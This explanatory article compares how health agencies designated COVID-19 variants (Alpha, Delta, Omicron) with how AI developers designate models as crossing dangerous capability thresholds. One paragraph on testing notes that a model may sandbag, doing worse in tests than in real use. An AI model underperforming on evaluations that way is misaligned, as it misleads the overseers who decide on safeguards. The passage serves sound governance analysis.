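# Designating elevated risk status for AI models when early evidence is thin

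## What a risk designation is and why it comes before proof

A risk designation is a formal decision to assign something that may be dangerous to a tier with predefined actions. Health agencies designate new variants of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. AI developers designate new models, the trained systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Both usually decide before anyone can show how dangerous the variant or model is.

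On 26 November 2021, two days after South Africa reported a new variant, the World Health Organization (WHO) named it Omicron and classified it as a "variant of concern", its highest tier. WHO's *Classification of Omicron (B.1.1.529)* (2021) cited a large number of mutations, a steep rise in infections in South Africa and preliminary signs of a higher risk of reinfection. On 28 November, WHO's *Update on Omicron* (2021) stated that it was not yet clear whether Omicron spread more easily than other variants or caused worse disease.

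On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its then-unreleased model Astra had reached "Critical" in cybersecurity. Critical is the higher of the company's two levels of dangerous capability. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the conclusion but no test scores. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of testing.

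### What a designation does

Each announcement came with specific actions. WHO asked countries to sequence more virus samples, upload complete genomes to a public database such as GISAID, and report their first cases under the International Health Regulations, the treaty that governs such notices. It also asked countries with the means to run field investigations and laboratory studies. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, set up monitoring of every use in which the model acts on its own, and said it would have government agencies and outside safety organisations test it.

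Much of this is research. WHO did not know how severe Omicron was, so it used the designation to get others to find out. OpenAI likewise kept testing, and on 1 September it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the Critical threshold. According to WHO's *Tracking SARS-CoV-2 variants*, the agency began sorting variants in late 2020 to set priorities for monitoring and research and to adjust the response to the pandemic. The European Union's disease agency, ECDC (2023), describes its own classification as a communication tool for alerting member countries.

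A designation is therefore an act by someone with the authority to set off a response, rather than a measurement. Measurements, such as a variant's growth rate or a model's score on a hacking test, can be accurate or inaccurate whatever anyone does about them. The person making a designation may rely on measurements, on forecasts, or on a judgement about how far to trust the measurements. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy under which the company assessed Astra, test results inform the decision, which is a "holistic judgment" on all the available evidence.

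Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, provided an unusually clear example of designating a risk before proof in November 2026. One of its thresholds concerns AI research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In a filing for investors on 10 November, the company said it had determined that it met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based the determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on anything it had observed in current models. The day before, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner sees no contradiction, since the earlier judgment concerned a single model and the filing concerned the direction of the company's research. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), an expected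 doubling counts as well as an observed one.

It can be hard to tell a designation from a warning. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) called the August finding a designation, while OpenAI used that word only for its firmer conclusion in September. Judged by its effects, the August decision was a designation, because the pauses and extra controls began then. OpenAI had already committed to start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal determination.

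### Variant tiers and capability thresholds

WHO sorts coronavirus variants that warrant attention into three tiers. Under its *Updated working definitions and primary actions for SARS-CoV-2 variants* (2023), a *variant under monitoring* has genetic changes that scientists suspect affect the virus's behaviour and shows early signs of outgrowing other variants, but its effect on people is still unclear. A *variant of interest* has changes with a predicted or known effect on the virus's behaviour, and it is outgrowing other variants in more than one world region while cases rise. For a *variant of concern*, WHO's experts must also conclude, with moderate or high confidence, that the variant causes more severe disease, puts a heavy burden on health systems, or substantially weakens vaccines' protection against severe disease. ECDC uses the same three names and explicitly ties them to the strength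 of the evidence that a variant's mutations matter, from weak in the lowest tier to moderate or high in the top one. A variant can therefore move up a tier because scientists have learned more about it, even if the virus has not changed.

A capability threshold is a level of ability, defined in advance, at which an AI developer must strengthen its safeguards. Developers link thresholds to safeguards in a published policy called a *frontier safety framework*. Under its framework, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. The framework covers only severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the lower threshold, High, when it significantly increases an existing risk. In biology, for example, a High model gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical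 threat, compared with what was possible with the tools of 2021. Developers call such an improvement over what a person could do without the model *uplift*. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model. A model reaches the higher threshold, Critical, when it introduces a new kind of threat without ready precedent, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development. Anthropic ties its thresholds to sets of safeguards, the best known of which is AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

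Public bodies designate variants. WHO decides on the advice of a standing group of independent experts, who use the Delphi method, giving their judgements in successive rounds until they approach consensus. ECDC and national agencies keep their own lists. For AI models, the designation is mostly made by the companies that build and sell them. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership accepts or rejects, and a board committee oversees the process. Anthropic describes its policy as voluntary, though it also argues that it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether a developer's case for safety is adequate. Governments have begun to take part. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, points out that lawmakers in California,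 New York and the EU built on such company frameworks when they wrote rules for advanced AI. The US government has also issued an order against two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

A company that designates its own model bears the cost of the delay, which gives it a reason to find the model safe. WHO has no product to delay, so it lacks this incentive. But a developer can examine a model before anyone outside the company has used it, while a health agency can examine a variant only after it has started infecting people.

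The definitions also change, so two designations with the same name, made a couple of years apart, may not mean the same thing. In 2021 WHO could call a variant "of concern" solely because it spread faster, but since 2023 faster spread alone has not been enough. Anthropic put nine versions of its policy into effect between September 2023 and July 2026. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

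### Why early evidence is thin

Evidence on a new SARS-CoV-2 variant arrives in a fairly fixed order, which Subissi, von Gottberg and colleagues describe from inside WHO's expert group in *An early warning system for emerging SARS-CoV-2 variants*. Genome sequences come first. Scientists compare them with the 2019 virus and with a running list of mutations known or suspected to matter, focusing on the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter human cells. The comparison is quick, but it supports only a guess about how the variant behaves. Subissi and colleagues say plainly that nobody can establish a variant of concern from genomes alone.

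Estimates of growth come next, based on how fast the variant's cases and its share of samples are rising, and where. These too can mislead at first, since a variant may rise because it spreads better or because it reached a city with an outbreak already under way. Laboratory tests of whether antibodies still block the virus are fairly reliable across laboratories. Severity is much harder to judge, because people fall ill some time after infection and reach hospital later still, the first cases may be mostly young, and a rise in admissions may reflect only a rise in infections. WHO expected it to take days to several weeks to learn how severe Omicron was. Good data on how well vaccines still protect people also take weeks, because enough vaccinated people must first be exposed to the virus.

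But the virus keeps spreading in the meantime. If cases double every three days, they multiply by 128 in three weeks of waiting. Subissi and colleagues concede that new variants can spread faster than scientists can assess them. Not every variant spreads that fast. For the five variants under monitoring in WHO's *Coronavirus (COVID-19) variant data* as of September 2025, designation came three to seven months after the earliest known sample, compared with 17 days for Omicron.

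For AI models, the quick evidence comes from automated tests. OpenAI runs them on every model its framework covers and sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model may have reached a threshold. The tests measure the danger only indirectly. For instance, a model might answer questions about how to fix a failed laboratory procedure, and testers then have to infer what a person in a lab could do with the answers. Slower work, which OpenAI calls "deep dives", follows. Experts try to get dangerous help out of the model, outside evaluators repeat the assessment, and in some cases people attempt real laboratory tasks. A laboratory trial that compares novices using the model with novices working without it takes months, and the company may have a newer model by the time the results are in.

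Even careful tests tend to underestimate what a model can do. Users keep finding better ways to prompt a model and connect it to tools, so OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's abilities. A model might also do worse in a test than in real use, which researchers call sandbagging. This matters because OpenAI's advisory group may clear a model on automated tests alone if the scores stay below preset thresholds, while slower studies are done on request.

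AI models also differ from virus variants in that evidence about an unreleased model exists only if somebody tests it. Evidence about a variant accumulates even if nobody has planned a study, because people catch the virus and some of them go to hospital.

### False alarms, delayed calls and ruling out

When evidence is thin, a designation can go wrong in two ways. A *false alarm* designates something that did not pose the named risk. The variant Theta carried several of the mutations that worried scientists most, and WHO made it a variant of interest, but it hardly spread, as Subissi and colleagues note. A *delayed call* comes after the risk has spread or caused harm. WHO named Delta a variant of concern on 11 May 2021, when it had already driven an enormous wave of infections in India. Waiting for better evidence makes false alarms rarer but delayed calls more common, so how long to wait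 depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

False alarms are easier to recognise with virus variants than with AI models. When a variant dies out, the case counts show it. When a developer puts strong safeguards on a model and no catastrophe follows, it is hard to tell from outside whether the safeguards worked or the model was never capable of the harm.

*Ruling out* a threshold means showing that a model is clearly below it. OpenAI did this for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, when it rated the model's hacking abilities High rather than Critical. Failing to rule out a threshold is a much weaker finding than showing that a model has crossed it. Testers can't place some models clearly on either side, so a framework has to specify whether to treat those models as above or below the threshold. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model could keep the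 company's ordinary safeguards only if it was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, so a model whose status was uncertain could not keep them.

A developer makes a *precautionary designation* when it has no proof that a model has crossed a risk threshold but cannot rule it out. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards on this basis in May 2025.

Such cases should become more common as models improve, since more of them will be near a threshold. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was becoming "increasingly difficult" and rested on more subjective judgements than it would like. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold but still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, so the public got part of what a designation would have required.

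A *downgrade*, which health agencies call "de-escalation", moves a variant or model to a lower tier or removes its designation. *Omicron Soup*, an explainer from the vaccine alliance Gavi, recounts that in March 2023 WHO reclassified Omicron's original lineage as a "previously circulating" variant of concern. By then, Omicron viruses made up more than 98% of publicly available sequences. WHO made the change because a single label for all of them no longer separated new threats from old ones, not because it thought the original designation was a false alarm.

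## Alpha and Delta: the first variant tiers and a late call

The UK designated Alpha a variant of concern on 18 December 2020, ten days after analysts first identified it as a distinct cluster and before any laboratory had results from the live virus. Delta turned out to spread even faster, but WHO did not designate it a variant of concern until seven months after its earliest known sample.

### Alpha: ten days from cluster to designation

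In November 2020, COVID-19 cases in Kent, a county south-east of London, kept climbing during England's second national lockdown, and nothing about who was catching the virus explained the rise. Public Health England (PHE), then England's health protection agency, examined the virus genomes it had. Chand, Myers and colleagues (2020) reported the results in a four-page memo dated 10 December, *Expanding cluster of a SARS-COV-2 variant in Kent and London*. Laboratories had sequenced only 255 of 6,130 Kent cases, about 4%, but 117 cases from one period in mid-November had closely similar genomes. These belonged to a larger cluster of 962 cases, mostly from Kent and north-east London, that was genetically very different from the rest of the UK data.

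The cluster had unusually many mutations. One of them, N501Y, was already known to make the spike protein bind more tightly to its receptor on human cells. The variant's weekly growth was 60% higher than that of other variants in the region (95% confidence interval: 30% to 89%).

None of this established that the mutations were the cause. On 11 December NERVTAG (2020), the government's advisory group on new respiratory viruses, recorded "no evidence apart from the rapid spread" for higher transmissibility, but still urged the health ministry to consider tighter controls in the affected areas. *New variant SRS-CoV-2* (2020), a draft paper by officials for a cabinet committee dated 13 December, instead left the existing rules unchanged and stated that nobody yet knew whether the variant was behind the rise in Kent. It counted 1,108 confirmed cases and estimated the true number at 10,000 or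 more. On 16 December the Scottish Government (2020) advisory group heard that some areas with steep rises did not have the variant, which counted against it as the cause.

At this stage, Public Health England told the public that there was "currently no evidence" of any effect on severity, antibodies or vaccines, which was accurate only because nobody had the data.

A quirk in a common PCR test moved the assessment forward. Three of the UK's large testing laboratories used a version that detects three pieces of the virus, including part of the S gene, which codes for the spike. Alpha lacks six letters of that gene, which prevents the probe from attaching, so the test is positive for the other two targets but negative for this one. Public Health England's *Investigation of novel SARS-CoV-2 variant 202012/01* (2020), the agency's first technical briefing on Alpha, used this pattern as a proxy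 for sequencing. More than 99% of the sequenced samples with the pattern had the deletion, compared with fewer than 0.1% of the others. Some older variants had the same deletion, so the pattern was a reliable sign of Alpha only in recent weeks. Alpha made up 5% of the genomes with the deletion in mid-October and 96% by the week of 30 November. For those recent weeks, analysts could estimate Alpha's share from every positive test in the three laboratories, without waiting two to three weeks for genomes.

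For each health-service area and week, Public Health England divided the next week's cases by that week's, separately for S-negative and S-positive tests. It raised each result to the power 6.5/7 to convert weekly growth into an approximate reproduction number (R), the average number of people each case infects. The exponent reflects the gap of about 6.5 days between one infection and the next. It then divided the S-negative figure by the S-positive one. If S-negative cases rose by half in a week while S-positive cases held steady, the ratio would be 1.5 to the power 6.5/7, or about 1.46. The average across England was 1.47. Comparing both viruses in the same place and week cancels out much of the effect of other influences on growth, such as local rules.

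According to a second model in the briefing, in an area where the older virus had an R of 0.8, and so was declining, the new variant on its own would have an R of 1.32 (interval 1.19 to 1.50). Restrictions that were enough to make the older virus decline would therefore still let the new variant spread.

On 18 December NERVTAG reviewed the early estimates and considered whether chance alone could explain Alpha's spread. Earlier variants had taken over without any clear advantage when infections were low, but Alpha had taken over while infections were common and had grown exponentially through a lockdown. The group declared "moderate confidence" that Alpha was substantially more transmissible. It could not draw any conclusion about severity, the ages of those infected or escape from antibodies. Public Health England designated Alpha a variant of concern that day.

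The next day the UK National Focal Point (2020) passed the finding to other European governments, with the same "moderate confidence", and the prime minister announced a stay-at-home order for London and much of south-east England. The advisers met again on 21 December, this time with the government's epidemic modellers. By then they had these estimates:

| Team | Data | Estimate (95% interval) |
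|---|---|---|
| Imperial College London | Variant's share of genomes | Grows 71% faster per 6.5 days (67–75%) |
| Imperial College London | S-gene signal in PCR tests | 47% more transmissible (34–59%) |
| Imperial College London | Regional R during lockdown | R higher by 0.39 (0.24–0.55) |
| London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine | Model fitted to hospital, death and infection data | 56% more transmissible (50–74%) |
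| University of Edinburgh | Genomes from Kent and London | Variant's own R is 1.57 (1.45–1.69) over one period and 1.72 (1.55–1.95) over another |

The first two intervals do not overlap, even though they come from the same team. Such an interval covers chance variation within one model but not the possibility that the model is wrong, so the narrow 67–75% was much less certain than it looked. Still, the results from every method agreed in direction, and within three days NERVTAG raised its confidence one step, to high.

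Outsiders had more trouble interpreting the figures. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to PHE's technical briefing document on the novel SARS-COV-2 variant* (2020), the biostatistician Sheila Bird complained that she could not make numerical sense of the figures presented over the weekend because they lacked swab dates and the proportion of swabs sent for sequencing. The briefing included some of the missing information, but it came two days after the restrictions were announced.

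The call was right but not early. The first known sample dated from 20 September, and a laboratory sequenced it in early October. The BMJ's *Covid-19* quotes Susan Hopkins of Public Health England, who explained that the virus mutates all the time and that this variant's importance became clear only in December. By late April 2021, 139 countries had reported the variant.

### WHO's first definitions

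WHO's tables date its own designation of Alpha to 18 December as well. WHO published its written definitions ten weeks later, on 25 February, in a special edition of its *COVID-19 Weekly Epidemiological Update* (2021).

A virus had to meet two conditions to count as a variant of interest. First, it had to behave differently from a reference virus, or have mutations that changed its proteins in ways known or suspected to affect its behaviour. Second, it had to be spreading in the community, have caused multiple cases or clusters, or have been detected in several countries.

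A variant of concern was a variant of interest that a comparative assessment had "demonstrated" to be associated with any of the following:

- higher transmissibility, or another harmful change in the epidemiology of COVID-19;
- higher virulence, or a change in the disease it causes;
- a loss of effectiveness in public health measures, tests, vaccines or treatments.

Both definitions also allowed WHO to place a variant in the tier on its own assessment, after consulting its working group on virus evolution.

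WHO deliberately set the two thresholds at different levels. The lower one was meant to keep surveillance sensitive enough to catch potentially important variants. The higher one was meant to focus attention on the worst variants and avoid diverting scarce resources.

For both tiers, WHO asked countries for genomes, field investigations and laboratory tests, as it later did for Omicron. Only the higher tier, variants of concern, required countries to report first cases under the International Health Regulations. WHO itself would track a variant of interest worldwide and coordinate laboratory work where needed. For a variant of concern, it would also carry out a rapid risk assessment if warranted, announce the designation and check whether its own guidance needed changing. Neither list included a lockdown or a travel ban. WHO advised governments to base such measures on local data.

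### Greek letters

By the spring of 2021 every important variant had several names. Alpha was B.1.1.7 in one scientific system, 20I/501Y.V1 in another, and VOC-20DEC-01 in the UK. Most people called it the Kent variant, and spoke of others as the Indian or South African variant. WHO (2021) called naming variants after places "stigmatizing and discriminatory", and on 31 May it gave each variant of interest or concern a Greek letter for public use, while scientists kept using the scientific names.

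Stigma was also a problem for surveillance. The place that first detects a variant is often one that sequences a lot, and the variant may have arisen somewhere else. If a government expects a discovery to attach its country's name to a dangerous virus, it has a reason to look less hard or report late. Experts consulted by WHO had raised this concern. They had also tried using an algorithm to invent neutral words, but it produced too few that were short, pronounceable and not already somebody's name.

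WHO gave letters only to variants it had designated, so the public could also recognize a designated variant by its letter. Some national labels remained in use. UKHSA's *What do we know about the new COVID-19 variants* (2021) explains that British officials sometimes designated a variant before WHO did, and so needed their own name for it.

### Delta, date by date

The name "Delta" did not yet exist in the months when an early warning would have mattered most. Scientists knew of a lineage called B.1.617, which had three branches. B.1.617.2 was later named Delta, and B.1.617.1 was named Kappa.

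WHO dates Delta's earliest documented sample to October 2020, in India. It assigned that date later. In April 2021 it still dated the first sample of this branch to December 2020, and that of the minor third branch to October.

India's sequencing consortium first detected B.1.617 as early as February 2021, one of its members told Reuters (2021). Early that month, cases had begun to rise in Amravati, Maharashtra, while they fell elsewhere in India. A state adviser, Subhash Salunke, says he phoned national officials in early March to ask for help sequencing samples from Amravati, but Reuters could not confirm his account (The Wire, *Health experts say India missed early alarm, let deadly coronavirus variant spread*). Five scientists on the consortium's advisory forum said the forum also warned officials in early March of a more contagious variant. India was then reporting fewer than 20,000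 cases a day, according to Fortune (2021).

On 24 March the consortium announced a "new double mutant variant". National Geographic reported that the consortium had sequenced less than 1% of the samples its laboratories had collected. WHO classified B.1.617 as a variant of interest on 4 April. In the week to 25 April India reported 2,172,063 new cases, about 310,000 a day and 38% of the world total. At that point the global database GISAID held just over 1,200 genomes of the whole lineage from all countries.

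The UK had revised its own tiers at the end of March. Public Health England's *SARS-CoV-2 variants of concern and variants under investigation in England* (2021) describes the lowest as a "signal in monitoring", for anything worth a further look. A "variant under investigation" needed community transmission and good predictive or laboratory evidence that its mutations were harmful. A "variant of concern" had to be demonstrably more transmissible, more virulent, better at escaping immunity or harder to test for, treat or vaccinate against.

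Public Health England put Kappa under investigation on 1 April. On 22 April it was still only monitoring Delta, though it had already found 94 Delta genomes in the UK, compared with 119 confirmed Kappa cases in England. It made Delta a variant of concern on 6 May, when there were 509 confirmed cases.

WHO followed on 10 May (11 May in its tables), designating the whole B.1.617 lineage. By then the lineage had reached more than 30 countries, according to the BBC's *WHO says India Covid variant of 'global concern'*. India's daily case count had been above 300,000 for almost three weeks. On 1 June WHO narrowed the designation to Delta alone, as Firstpost's *WHO says only one strain of B.1.617 COVID-19 mutation* reported, and moved Kappa down a tier.

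### Why the call came late

Thin sequencing is the usual explanation, and it fits the first four months best. From October to February nobody seems to have noticed the lineage at all. Yet England found Alpha with only 4% of Kent's cases sequenced. Its investigators had a local rise to chase and a PCR signal that let them follow the variant in near real time. Amravati offered the first of these, and if Salunke's account is right, the request for more sequencing went up the line and did not get far. The second was not available, because Delta does not have the deletion that gave Alpha away. (In England, where nearly everyone had Alpha by then, the test worked in reverse: a positive S result pointed to Delta, and it was one reason the agency suspected in May that genomes were undercounting it.)

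Sequencing explains much less of what happened after February. By then, Indian scientists had seen the lineage, and WHO had it in the lower tier for 37 days before moving it up.

Another explanation is that attention was on Kappa rather than its sister lineage, Delta, and there is good evidence for this in the UK. The "double mutant" in the headlines had two spike mutations, L452R and E484Q, and Delta has only the first. In its April briefing, Public Health England justified investigating Kappa by its mutations and apparent spread, and left Delta in monitoring because of its "lesser mutation profile". The same passage noted that Delta "appears to have recent expansion", which turned out to be a better guide than its mutations. The UK's rules encouraged this decision by placing lineages with high apparent growth but inconclusive mutation data in the lowest tier, so a fast-growing variant with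 unremarkable mutations would stay there until laboratory work caught up.

This mattered less at WHO, which had put the whole lineage in one tier, so Delta was never left out. Pooling the branches may still have obscured how fast Delta was spreading, because its growth was averaged with that of slower ones. As late as 25 May, WHO said its designation rested mainly on findings for Kappa and Delta together.

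On 27 April WHO reported that its preliminary modelling suggested B.1.617 was growing faster than other variants in India. It kept the lineage at "of interest", and had reason to, because other variants, including Alpha, were also spreading quickly there, and elections and religious festivals had drawn large crowds. England's evidence on Alpha had been clearer, with growth under lockdown and several independent analyses. India's data in April did not meet the bar if "demonstrated" is read literally.

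But it is hard to see that the evidence met the bar on 10 May either. Cullinan (2021), in *WHO Upgrades Virus Mutation Driving India's COVID Surge To 'Variant of Concern'*, reported that Maria Van Kerkhove, WHO's technical lead on COVID-19, spoke that day of "some available information to suggest increased transmissibility". WHO could have said nearly the same two weeks earlier, and the "or" in its definition would have allowed it to act then. So the bar probably delayed the designation by a couple of weeks, more because WHO was cautious than because of the wording. Most of the seven months had passed before the question of the top tier arose.

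### What an earlier call could have changed

A WHO designation in March or April would probably not have changed much in India by itself. The government already had a warning from its own scientists in early March, when cases were under a fifteenth of their later level. Four of those scientists said the government did not seek major restrictions, according to RNZ's *Scientists say India government ignored warnings amid coronavirus surge* (2021), a Reuters report. A designation would have added outside pressure and publicity, but little information and few new duties, since the lower tier already included requests for genomes and field studies.

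Countries that Delta had barely reached had more to gain. England's first sequenced case dated from 28 March, and by 12 May there were 2,884, according to *Response to three Public Health England papers about the B.1.617.2 variant* (2021) by Independent SAGE, a group of scientists independent of government. Travellers from India could isolate at home until 23 April, when the UK began to require supervised quarantine. By 5 May fewer than a third of the confirmed Delta cases had a known link to travel, so the variant was already spreading locally. Requiring quarantine three weeks earlier, when Kappa was put under investigation, would have kept some of the first cases out.

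It would not have kept Delta out for good, because a variant with that growth advantage was already present in dozens of countries. But a delay of a few weeks would have helped in the middle of a vaccination campaign, because one dose protected people noticeably less well against Delta than against Alpha, while two doses protected them almost as well against Delta as against Alpha.

The quarantine rule also shows that a government can act before a variant reaches the top tier. The UK imposed it while Delta was still only a signal in monitoring. Because the rule applied to everyone arriving from India, it worked against all three branches, so watching the wrong one did less harm at the border than it might have.

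### Grading each property separately

The UK also had a risk assessment grid for variants, which made its tiers less all-or-nothing. NERVTAG revised the grid in early December 2020 and planned to pilot it on a strain from Danish mink. Within days, NERVTAG asked Public Health England to fill it in for the Kent variant.

The grid assesses each property of a variant separately: whether it came from animals, how well it spreads between people, how severe the illness is, and whether it evades natural immunity, vaccines or drugs. Each property gets two marks. One is a red, amber or green colour that shows how worrying the finding is, based on a ranked set of descriptions. For vaccines, these range from no sign of a relevant difference, through structural data and then laboratory evidence of evasion, to frequent vaccine failure or reduced effectiveness in people.

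The other mark is for confidence. "Low" means that evidence is scarce or poor, or that experts disagree. "Moderate" means adequate evidence, which can include unpublished but consistent results, arguments by analogy or the opinion of at least two trusted experts. "High" requires good evidence from several reliable sources and agreement among experts.

Public Health England published its first grid for Delta on 7 May, the day after the designation, and kept reissuing it as Public Health England's *Risk assessment for SARS-CoV-2 variant* (2021). The confidence marks changed as follows:

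| Property | 7 May | 21 May | 10 June | 8 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads more easily | Moderate | High | High | High |
| More severe illness | Too little information | Too little information | Low | Low |
| Evades natural immunity | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Evades vaccines | Low | Moderate after one dose, low after two | High | High |

A "low" here describes the evidence, not the size of the danger, and is easy to misread. The vaccine row shows the system working well. On 7 May Public Health England had only laboratory results on individual mutations. Two weeks later it had data from vaccinated people, which showed that protection against symptomatic infection after one dose was about 20 percentage points lower for Delta than for Alpha. By 10 June it had matching results from England and Scotland, backed by several laboratories.

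A mark also depends on what the variant is compared with. Delta's "high" for transmissibility on 21 May was for spreading better than the original virus. Public Health England considered it only "likely" at that stage that Delta also spread better than Alpha, and had raised this to "highly likely" by 3 June.

Severity took the longest to establish. In early June WHO cited an English analysis in which people with Delta were 2.61 times as likely to be admitted to hospital as people with Alpha, with an interval from 1.56 to 4.36. A month later Public Health England still had low confidence in the finding, because recent hospital data were incomplete and patients already in hospital did not seem to be sicker. If the agency had waited for a firm answer on severity, it would not have designated Delta in May, or even by early July.

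## Omicron: a designation two days after the first report

South Africa reported Omicron, then known as B.1.1.529, on 24 November 2021. WHO put it in the top tier two days later, while its severity and much else about it were still unknown. The designation came 17 days after the earliest known sample, compared with seven months for Delta.

### From a missing PCR signal to a new variant

Lister and McKenzie, in *How South African scientists discovered Omicron*, trace the discovery to early November, when technicians at Lancet Laboratories, a private testing company, noticed that PCR tests in Pretoria were failing to detect the virus's S gene. English analysts had used the same failure to track Alpha a year earlier, but hardly anyone in South Africa still had Alpha, so the signal pointed to something else.

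On 19 November Raquel Viana, Lancet's head of science, sequenced eight of the odd samples. She found so many mutations that she suspected an error, according to Reuters' *How South African scientists spotted the Omicron Covid variant*. She sent the samples to the National Institute for Communicable Diseases (NICD), a public laboratory, which got the same result over the weekend. These eight samples could not show how common the variant was, because they had been chosen for a strange signal. *Rapid epidemic expansion of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron variant in southern Africa* (Viana, Moyo and colleagues, 2022) reports that the new variant was also in 29 of 32 routine samples from across Gauteng, the province that includes Johannesburg and Pretoria. Scientists in Botswana had independently found it in four visitors on a diplomatic mission, and they uploaded the genomes on 23 November.

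South Africa announced the variant on 25 November. NICD's *New Covid-19 variant detected in SA* (2021) reported only 22 cases confirmed by sequencing. Daily COVID-19 cases nationwide had risen from about 200 the week before to 2,465, according to DW's *S. Africa's new COVID variant a 'serious concern'* (2021). Christina Pagel, a scientist at University College London, called the variant "extremely worrying", while her colleague Francois Balloux saw no reason for great concern unless it became more common.

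WHO had already added the variant to its monitoring list (BusinessTech's *Health authorities on 'high alert' as new Covid variant emerges*, 2021), and its expert group would meet the next day at South Africa's request. Tulio de Oliveira, a bioinformatician who helped lead the South African work, told reporters he expected the meeting to give the variant a Greek name, which would in effect designate it (SAnews' *New COVID-19 variant detected in SA*, 2021).

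### What the experts knew on 26 November

The genome was the most striking evidence. WHO's *Enhancing Readiness for Omicron (B.1.1.529)*, a technical brief from 28 November 2021, reports 26 to 32 changes in the spike protein. Beta, a variant already known for evading antibodies, had seven. Scientists had seen some of Omicron's changes in earlier variants and could guess at their effects. But Richard Lessells, an infectious disease specialist on the South African team, said at the briefing that only laboratory studies would show whether the guesses were right.

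Researchers could use the PCR signal to see how far the variant had spread without waiting for genome sequencing. By 24 November, more than two-thirds of positive tests in Gauteng showed the signal.

Infections in Gauteng were also rising steeply. The share of tests that were positive rose from under 1% in the week of 31 October to 16% in the week of 21 November. Yet this was weaker evidence than England had on Alpha, which became dominant while infections were common. Omicron began to spread rapidly when South Africa was recording only 100 to 200 cases a day, and the first outbreaks were at universities. When cases are that low, a few large outbreaks can make any variant dominant.

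Lastly, South Africa's surveillance team had noticed more people than expected testing positive for a second time.

Nearly all other evidence was missing. No laboratory had yet reported how well antibodies blocked the virus, nobody had data on vaccinated people, and WHO knew of no deaths. Many of the first patients were students, who rarely become seriously ill with any variant. In its brief, WHO named three main uncertainties, which cover most of the grounds for designating a variant of concern: how easily Omicron spread and why, how well vaccines protected against it, and whether it caused more or less severe illness.

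### The exception clause

In its statement on 26 November, WHO justified the designation by citing evidence "indicative of a detrimental change in COVID-19 epidemiology". The definition in the same statement required a comparative assessment to have "demonstrated" such a change. The variant also had to qualify first as a variant of interest, which by then usually meant a growing share of cases in several countries. Omicron was clearly growing in only one country when WHO moved it straight from the lowest tier to the highest.

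WHO's definitions page, in a copy from late November 2021, allowed it to designate "variants not otherwise meeting all criteria" in any of the three tiers after consulting its expert group (WHO). WHO did not cite this clause for Omicron, but the designation appears to depend on it. On 28 November WHO said that studies were still under way to find out whether Omicron or something else was behind the steep rise in cases, so a detrimental change in the variant had not yet been demonstrated. The designation would meet the ordinary criteria only if a steep rise in cases alongside a new variant were enough to count as such a change.

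Without the clause, the designation would have had to wait for a proper comparison, which needed antibody tests at the least. Laboratories published the first antibody results in the second week of December, and growth estimates from a second country would have taken about as long. By 16 December, 87 countries had detected Omicron, according to Viana and colleagues.

The clause is still loose, because it sets no minimum of evidence. WHO could use it to designate a variant on mutations alone, and the only check is the duty to consult the experts. The clause also does not explain why WHO moved so much faster than it had with Delta, since WHO already had a similar power in April 2021 and did not use it. The experience with Delta and Omicron's far more alarming genome probably explain more of the difference than the wording does.

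WHO's stricter 2023 definition would make the same decision harder, because on 26 November 2021 the experts could not have had even moderate confidence about Omicron's severity, its burden on hospitals or how well vaccines worked against it.

### How the early judgements held up

Omicron did have a large growth advantage. Viana and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the weekly shares of Omicron and Delta among genomes from Gauteng, and estimated an advantage of 0.24 per day (95% confidence interval: 0.16 to 0.33). At that rate, if the two variants were equally common one Monday, there would be about 5.4 Omicron cases for every Delta case the next Monday (e^(0.24 × 7) ≈ 5.4). The true advantage may be smaller, because laboratories had sought out samples with the missing S gene and early outbreaks may have inflated the estimate.

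England was a harder test because Delta was causing 30,000 to 50,000 recorded cases a day there. England reported its first Omicron case on 27 November. By the week of 10 January, Omicron made up more than 99% of sequenced cases (Nyberg, Ferguson and colleagues, 2022, *Comparative analysis of the risks of hospitalisation and death associated with SARS-CoV-2*).

The reinfection signal held up best. In *Increased risk of SARS-CoV-2 reinfection associated with emergence of Omicron*, Pulliam, van Schalkwyk and colleagues (2022) analyzed every confirmed case in South Africa, counting a positive test as a suspected reinfection if it came at least 90 days after the person's last one. They fitted a model to the first two waves and projected how many reinfections to expect if past infection kept protecting people equally well. Reinfections stayed within the projected range throughout the Delta wave,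 reached the top of that range in early November 2021, and then rose far above it.

In the Delta wave, a person with an earlier infection had about 9% of the infection risk of a person without one. In the Omicron wave this rose to 27%. The percentages depend on assumptions about how many infections went undetected, but the increase does not. This evidence was also more informative than antibody tests would have been, because Beta and Delta had evaded antibodies in the laboratory too, yet Pulliam and colleagues found no rise in reinfections with either.

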